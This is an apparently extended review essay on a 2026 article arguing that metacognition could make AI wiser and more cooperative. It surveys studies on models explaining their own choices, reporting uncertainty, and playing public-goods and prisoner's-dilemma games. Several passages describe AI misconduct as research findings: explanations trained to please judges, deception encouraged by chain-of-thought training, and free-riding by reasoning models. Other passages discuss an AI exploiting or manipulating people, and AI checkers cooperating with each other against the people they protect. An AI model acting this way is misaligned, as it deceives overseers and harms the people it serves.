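In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can accurately report the reasons for their choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent weighed five features, such as ceiling height, using randomly assigned weights that the training examples never stated. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature.

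The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for new kinds of choices, where the researchers had not instilled any weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best result obtained with people is about 0.80.

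These results could encourage Johnson and his co-authors, since training made models describe their reasons more accurately and the improvement carried over to other decisions. But Plunkett and colleagues do not say that the models introspected. Training a model to prefer high ceilings might also have taught it to say that it prefers them. The choices were also simple, with a few measurable features adding up to a score, whereas Johnson and his co-authors want AI to handle problems wisely when nobody can score them this way.

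In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what happens inside them, using methods that examine the network directly to get the correct answers. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. Both studies trained models to report accurately, not to be wise. They are good evidence that developers can improve explanations, but they do not show that better metacognition in general would improve them.

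### Admitting uncertainty

A model could accurately estimate how likely its answer is to be right without having information about how it produced that answer. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, compare asking a model how confident it is with calculating its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. The calculated figure distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better, so models have information about their uncertainty that they do not express. Steyvers and Peters suggest that training may be partly responsible, because developers adjust models towards responses that people prefer, and people tend to prefer responses that don't express doubt.

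Training can also improve a model's self-monitoring. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, measured how often models assigned higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one, where 50% is chance. On a broad test of academic knowledge, training on similar questions raised the figure from 57% to 72%, but training on school mathematics raised it only to 59%. Training on three kinds of question at once raised it from 67% to 75% on unfamiliar medical questions, but only from 55% to 58% on legal ones. Developers therefore can't assume that better self-monitoring in one field will carry over to another.

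Knowing many facts and admitting ignorance are different abilities. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong guesses. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly (67%), but MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, guessed least often when it did not know the answer (1% of the time). That low rate does not prove self-knowledge, because any model could reach it by declining almost every question.

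Users must also interpret what a model tells them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read models' explanations of their answers and estimate the chance that each answer was right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations. The researchers then varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's calculated confidence, people were better at judging its accuracy and telling right answers from wrong ones. Such wording helps, although belief digitization may lead people to ignore the doubt when they decide what to do.

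### Rewarding explanations that people accept

Johnson and his co-authors propose that models narrate their metacognition by thinking aloud in plain language. Developers could train them on examples of explanations or find new ways to prompt a chain of thought, and interfaces could show users the model's uncertainty and reasoning. But thinking aloud does not guarantee a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues reached the same mixed conclusions when they used models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. Plunkett and colleagues add that many researchers consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their chains of thought, because this could encourage deception.

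The 2026 article also suggests training models on the "acceptability" of their explanations, but it does not say what makes an explanation acceptable. Research in Johnson's earlier field gives reason for concern, though applying it here is an inference. People find simple explanations more satisfying even when they know the probabilities. They also tend to prefer answers that express no doubt and to trust longer explanations more. If people with these preferences judged a model's explanations, training could reward the model for giving satisfying reasons, whether or not they were its actual reasons.

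Johnson and his co-authors also warn that an output "may please a human judge for the wrong reasons", which they called a possible form of deception in the preprint. They propose rewarding only the correct combination of strategy and answer, so a model that recommended consulting a colleague but gave a poor reason would receive no reward. But this remedy cannot show that the stated strategy produced the answer, and a model could learn to name whichever strategy the judge expects.

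*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains a model's explanations against its observed behaviour instead of relying on the judge's approval. A related idea in the preprint was to train models to defend their choices to wise people under cross-examination. This training would be harder to fool if the examiners also tested the answers. They could ask an AI in Daphne's position what it would have done if the junior colleague had not known the patient's history, then give it that case and see whether it does what it said.

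## Whether taking others' perspectives would make AI cooperate

Both the people who rely on an AI and the other parties it deals with need it to do what it said it would do. Johnson and colleagues expect metacognition to help AI with all three elements of cooperation: understanding the other party, communicating reliably and making believable promises.

### What cooperation requires

In the preprint, Johnson and colleagues mention a self-driving car that has to negotiate traffic. Suppose the car reaches a junction at the same moment as a human driver. To predict what she will do, it needs theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. It could imagine itself in her place, or assume she is rational and infer her goals from her movements. If she edges forward, she probably wants to go first.

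Now she flashes her headlights, which could mean "go ahead" or "watch out". The car has to decide what the signal means and whether to trust it. Even young children judge speakers by whether they have been right before and whether they have something to gain by misleading others. Older listeners can also check whether an argument is sound. Without such checks, liars could exploit people so easily that people would stop trusting each other.

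Suppose the car signals that it will wait. The driver will pull out only if she believes it, so the signal has to work as a commitment. People can believe each other's promises because those who break them risk punishment and a bad reputation, and expect to feel guilt or shame.

Metacognition is needed to manage these strategies. If the driver flashes her lights but keeps rolling, the car has to decide which cue to rely on. It also has to recognise when it cannot judge her intentions, and find out what she can do, including whether she can see the car. This reasoning still extends from people to machines only by analogy. A car might handle the junction just as well with a better model of human driving, without better metacognition.

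Understanding a driver's goals is also different from caring about them. A self-driving car that could predict that a driver would always brake to avoid a crash could use that prediction to cut in front of her. Better theory of mind would therefore help the car exploit her as well as cooperate with her.

Prediction is also circular, because what the car and the driver should each do depends on what the other will do. Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan, in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, argue that many accounts of mind-reading have this problem. Their alternative is virtual bargaining, in which each party works out what the two would agree to if they could talk. The car and the driver might both conclude that whoever is on the smaller road should wait. Virtual bargaining is closer than prediction to the perspectival metacognition that Johnson and his co-authors want, because each party looks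 for an arrangement both would accept.

### How people read other minds

The preprint cites one of Johnson's own studies, *Do the right thing* (Johnson and Rips, 2015), which found that people expect others to choose the best available option. When people judged how responsible someone was for an outcome, they considered the options the chooser had rejected, and held the chooser less responsible if one of those was better. In related work, people expected others to choose the best option even when the chooser could not have known which it was.

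This expectation also affects blame. *Optimality Bias in Moral Judgment* (De Freitas and Johnson, 2018) found that people judge a less-than-best choice more harshly because they find it harder to explain, regardless of whether they think the person was ignorant or negligent. Johnson told the Yale Daily News (*In decisions assigning responsibility is about more than the outcome*, 2015) that people may also expect too much of others when dealing with businesses or governments.

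An AI that assumed its partners were rational would make the same mistake. In the preprint, Johnson and colleagues warn that an AI would be bad at persuading people to cooperate if it assumed they could follow reasoning as complex as its own. They add that people don't blindly assume others are rational, but consider, for example, whether someone is acting from habit. Knowing when to drop that assumption takes metacognition, so this is one of the better cases for their argument.

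In his dissertation, Johnson also tested whether people use his explanatory shortcuts to work out what others intend. In one story, Daniel puts on an apron whenever he plans to cook either of two equally common dishes, but preheats the oven for only one of them. You see him put on the apron, but you leave before you can see whether he preheats the oven. The evidence favours neither dish, but 92 people leaned slightly towards the one that did not need the oven, averaging −0.37 on a scale from −5 to +5. A similar story without intentions averaged −0.19, too close to zero to count as a bias, though the two results did not differ reliably.

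The preference for simple explanations was much stronger. This time Daniel puts on the apron and preheats the oven. He plans either one dish that needs both or two dishes that need one each. The 66 participants strongly favoured the single dish (−3.77). Their preference weakened to −2.77 when the plans led to the actions only some of the time, even though both explanations still fitted about equally well, as in the disease studies. Johnson accepts that people may reasonably expect a cook to make one dish rather than two, but this would not explain the preference in all of his stories.

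People tend to prefer explanations that make no predictions that haven't been checked, which leaves them open to manipulation. Johnson points out that negotiators try to control what the other side can see, and could exploit this preference. A seller could conceal evidence of a hidden motive, and buyers would tend to assume an innocent one. An AI that understood human reasoning could do this more consistently than a person. Johnson and colleagues leave open whether wiser AI would reduce or increase the danger of malicious use.

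### Failing to see what the other side gains

Sometimes people do not cooperate because they do not see that both sides could gain. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2018), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, asked 86 people about 12 everyday exchanges, such as Sally paying Tony $30 for a shirt. Economists hold that both must expect to benefit, since Sally would keep her money if she did not value the shirt more than the $30. But 88% of participants thought at least one of the exchanges produced no overall gain. On average, they said the buyer ended up worse off in 2.5 of 8 purchases, and the seller in only 0.5. They were even more pessimistic about barter, judging that about half the swaps produced no overall gain.

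The researchers then repeated the study with new participants and gave reasons for each exchange. One group read, for example, that Sally loved Taylor Swift, who had once worn a shirt like this one. Another group read only that Sally wanted the shirt. The share who saw at least one exchange as bringing no overall gain fell to 41% in the first group and 39% in the second. The second group's reason added little information, since anyone who freely buys a shirt presumably wants it. Johnson and his colleagues concluded that people do not spontaneously consider the buyer's point of view. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer, and it did not correct the other error they identified, confusing money with wealth, as participants still thought that buyers lost more often than sellers. Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2021) later named these two errors as the most important causes in *Win–win denial*.

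This work, which the 2026 article does not cite, supports the idea that taking another's perspective can reveal a shared gain. An AI helping two people negotiate could tell each of them why the other wants the deal. But cooperation often requires people to give something up, and the participants did not have to, because they were judging other people's purchases.

### Wise deliberation in people

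To argue that wise AI might care about the common good, Johnson and his co-authors rely chiefly on an experiment by one of their own number. Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel (2017), in *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*, had people play a public goods game, in which each player does best by keeping her money but the group does best if everyone gives. They gave four anonymous players 40 cents each, doubled whatever the players put into a shared pot, and divided it equally. A player therefore ended up with:

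payoff = 40 − own contribution + (total contributions ÷ 2)

A player gets back only half a cent for each cent she gives. If everyone gives everything, each player gets 80 cents, and if nobody gives, each keeps 40. But a player who keeps her money while the other three give all of theirs gets 100 cents, and a player who is the only one to give everything is left with 20.

In the first study, 634 people also described how they had thought about a recent conflict with a friend, and the researchers scored their answers for signs of wisdom such as intellectual humility and a search for compromise. They told some participants to decide within 10 seconds and others to think for at least 10. People with higher wisdom scores gave more, but only in the group told to think longer. The 2026 article leaves out this condition when it describes wise people as more oriented towards the common good. The study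 did not assign wisdom at random, so some other trait could explain the link.

The next two studies came closer to testing cause. In the first, the researchers asked half of 547 people to think about the game in the first person and the other half to think as if observing themselves, using their own names and third-person pronouns. In the last study, 464 people saw a banner reading either "here and now" or "bird's-eye view". In both studies, people with the first-person instruction or the "here and now" banner gave less if they took longer to decide. The decline was much smaller, and not statistically significant, among people given the observer's viewpoint. They also mentioned fairness and shared interests more often afterwards.

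Because the researchers assigned the viewpoints at random, they have good evidence that viewpoint changed the relationship between decision time and giving. The evidence that viewpoint changed the effect of thinking itself is weaker, because participants mostly chose how long to take, and those who took longer may have been more torn. When the researchers told some participants in the last study to wait, the instruction had no direct effect on giving, whichever banner they saw.

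Other researchers dispute whether thinking reduces cooperation. Goeschl and Lohse separated players who seemed to be cooperating from those who seemed to have misunderstood the game, and found that time pressure reduced giving among the cooperators. If they are right, people may need less protection against the effects of deliberation than Grossmann and his colleagues supposed. Andor, Grossmann and colleagues (2024) found further evidence linking wisdom to generosity. Wise reasoning was associated with climate donations in each country they sampled, though the strength of the association varied.

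The public goods game also leaves out much of what Johnson and his co-authors mean by cooperation, because the players interacted only once, anonymously, and could not talk or make promises. At most, the experiments show that taking an observer's viewpoint keeps people from becoming more selfish as they think. They cannot show that it would make a machine care about others if it didn't already.

### Language models in cooperation games

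Researchers have since given language models the same kind of game. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played a single round with four players, in which it could contribute all its money or keep it. It cooperated less often when it wrote out its reasoning first, and even less as the number of reasoning steps increased. Asking it to reconsider its decision also reduced cooperation. Self-review is a simple form of metacognition, so this result counts against the idea that metacognition in general makes AI more cooperative.

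*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared several kinds of models in a version of the game where players could join an institution whose members could pay to enforce cooperation. Reasoning models, such as o1-mini, tended to take the benefits without contributing, whereas the conventional model Llama-3.3-70B cooperated. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a player in a one-off game who cares only about her own payoff does best by keeping her money, and better reasoning makes her more likely to realize this.

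Johnson and his co-authors could answer that they want a kind of metacognition that includes other people's perspectives. *Social Chain-of-Thought*, a method described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, comes closer to this by having a model predict the other player's move before choosing its own. Its inventors designed it because they had noticed that models could predict what a partner would do without acting on the prediction. This matters most in coordination games where two players want to end up at the same event but each prefers a different one. A model may recognize that its partner is taking turns and still fail to take turns itself. The method improved coordination, including with human partners, but players in such a game already want to match each other. In a public goods game, correctly predicting that everyone else will give doesn't make it less profitable to keep one's own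 money.

A model can also cooperate for purely selfish reasons. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models that were told to maximise their own points and were told how similar the other player's reasoning was to theirs. This information could lead them to cooperate. If the other player reasons exactly as the model does, it will probably make the same choice, so the model can expect either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and mutual cooperation earns more points. This reasoning requires an accurate view of the other player but no concern for it. It also gives AIs a reason to cooperate with one another that does not extend to people, who reason differently.

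Some models cooperate often without such prompting, but not always at the right time. The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner, which makes it worthwhile to build trust, and only 28.5% when their partners changed. Several models kept cooperating even when their partners changed. A player who ignores that change is not showing the context adaptability that Johnson and his co-authors value, and a stranger could take advantage of it.

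*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness. Language models played in a tournament against 240 classical strategies and did at least as well as the best of them, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. But the models adapted less well than people when the environment changed.

How much models cooperate in these experiments can even depend on details that should not matter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number, which does not change the game's logic, made some models more cooperative and others less. The effect also varied with the language of the prompt, although the researchers caution that their translations differed in wording. How much a model cooperates in one version of a game is therefore weak evidence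 of how it would treat a partner in other situations.

These experiments mostly changed prompts or compared existing models. A better test of Johnson's argument would be to train one group of models in perspectival metacognition and a matched group in ordinary reasoning, then see which kept agreements when they could gain by breaking them. Without the second group, any improvement might come from the extra training itself.

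### What would make an AI's promises believable

Guilt makes a person's promise believable because others know how guilt feels and expect her to avoid it. Johnson and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since people cannot know what it is like to be an AI, or whether it is like anything at all. If an AI said it would feel terrible about letting someone down, that would give the person little reason to trust it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people and AIs may need different ways of making commitments, but do not say what these would be.

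Reputation might support cooperation, because it needs no shared emotions. But a reputation is useful only if past behaviour predicts future behaviour, and a developer can replace a model overnight with one that behaves differently. AIs may also judge the reputations of others. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) examined how models rate people who help or refuse to help, and calculated how much cooperation would follow if a population adopted each model's standards. The results differed between models. When the researchers asked the models to maximise cooperation, they all moved towards the simple rule of approving of people who help and disapproving of those who refuse, whatever the reputation of the person in need. Whoever writes a model's instructions could therefore change who gets a good reputation.

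Johnson and his co-authors also look to institutions, which let strangers cooperate without trusting each other's character. At the junction, traffic law gives both drivers a rule and a reason to follow it. For AI, a court could hold the company behind a car responsible even if the car feels no shame. But traffic law works partly because drivers cannot opt out. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, the models could choose whether to join the institution that enforced cooperation, and its existence did not stop reasoning models from free-riding.

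Johnson and colleagues also propose having several AIs check one another, either by requiring independent systems to agree before acting on a critical task or by having separately trained AIs challenge each other's reasoning in a debate. This could catch one system's overconfidence or false claims. But the checkers must be willing to disagree, and the experiments on similarity suggest that AIs that reason alike may cooperate with each other more easily, perhaps at the expense of the people they are supposed to protect. Two copies of the same model would also probably miss the same errors.
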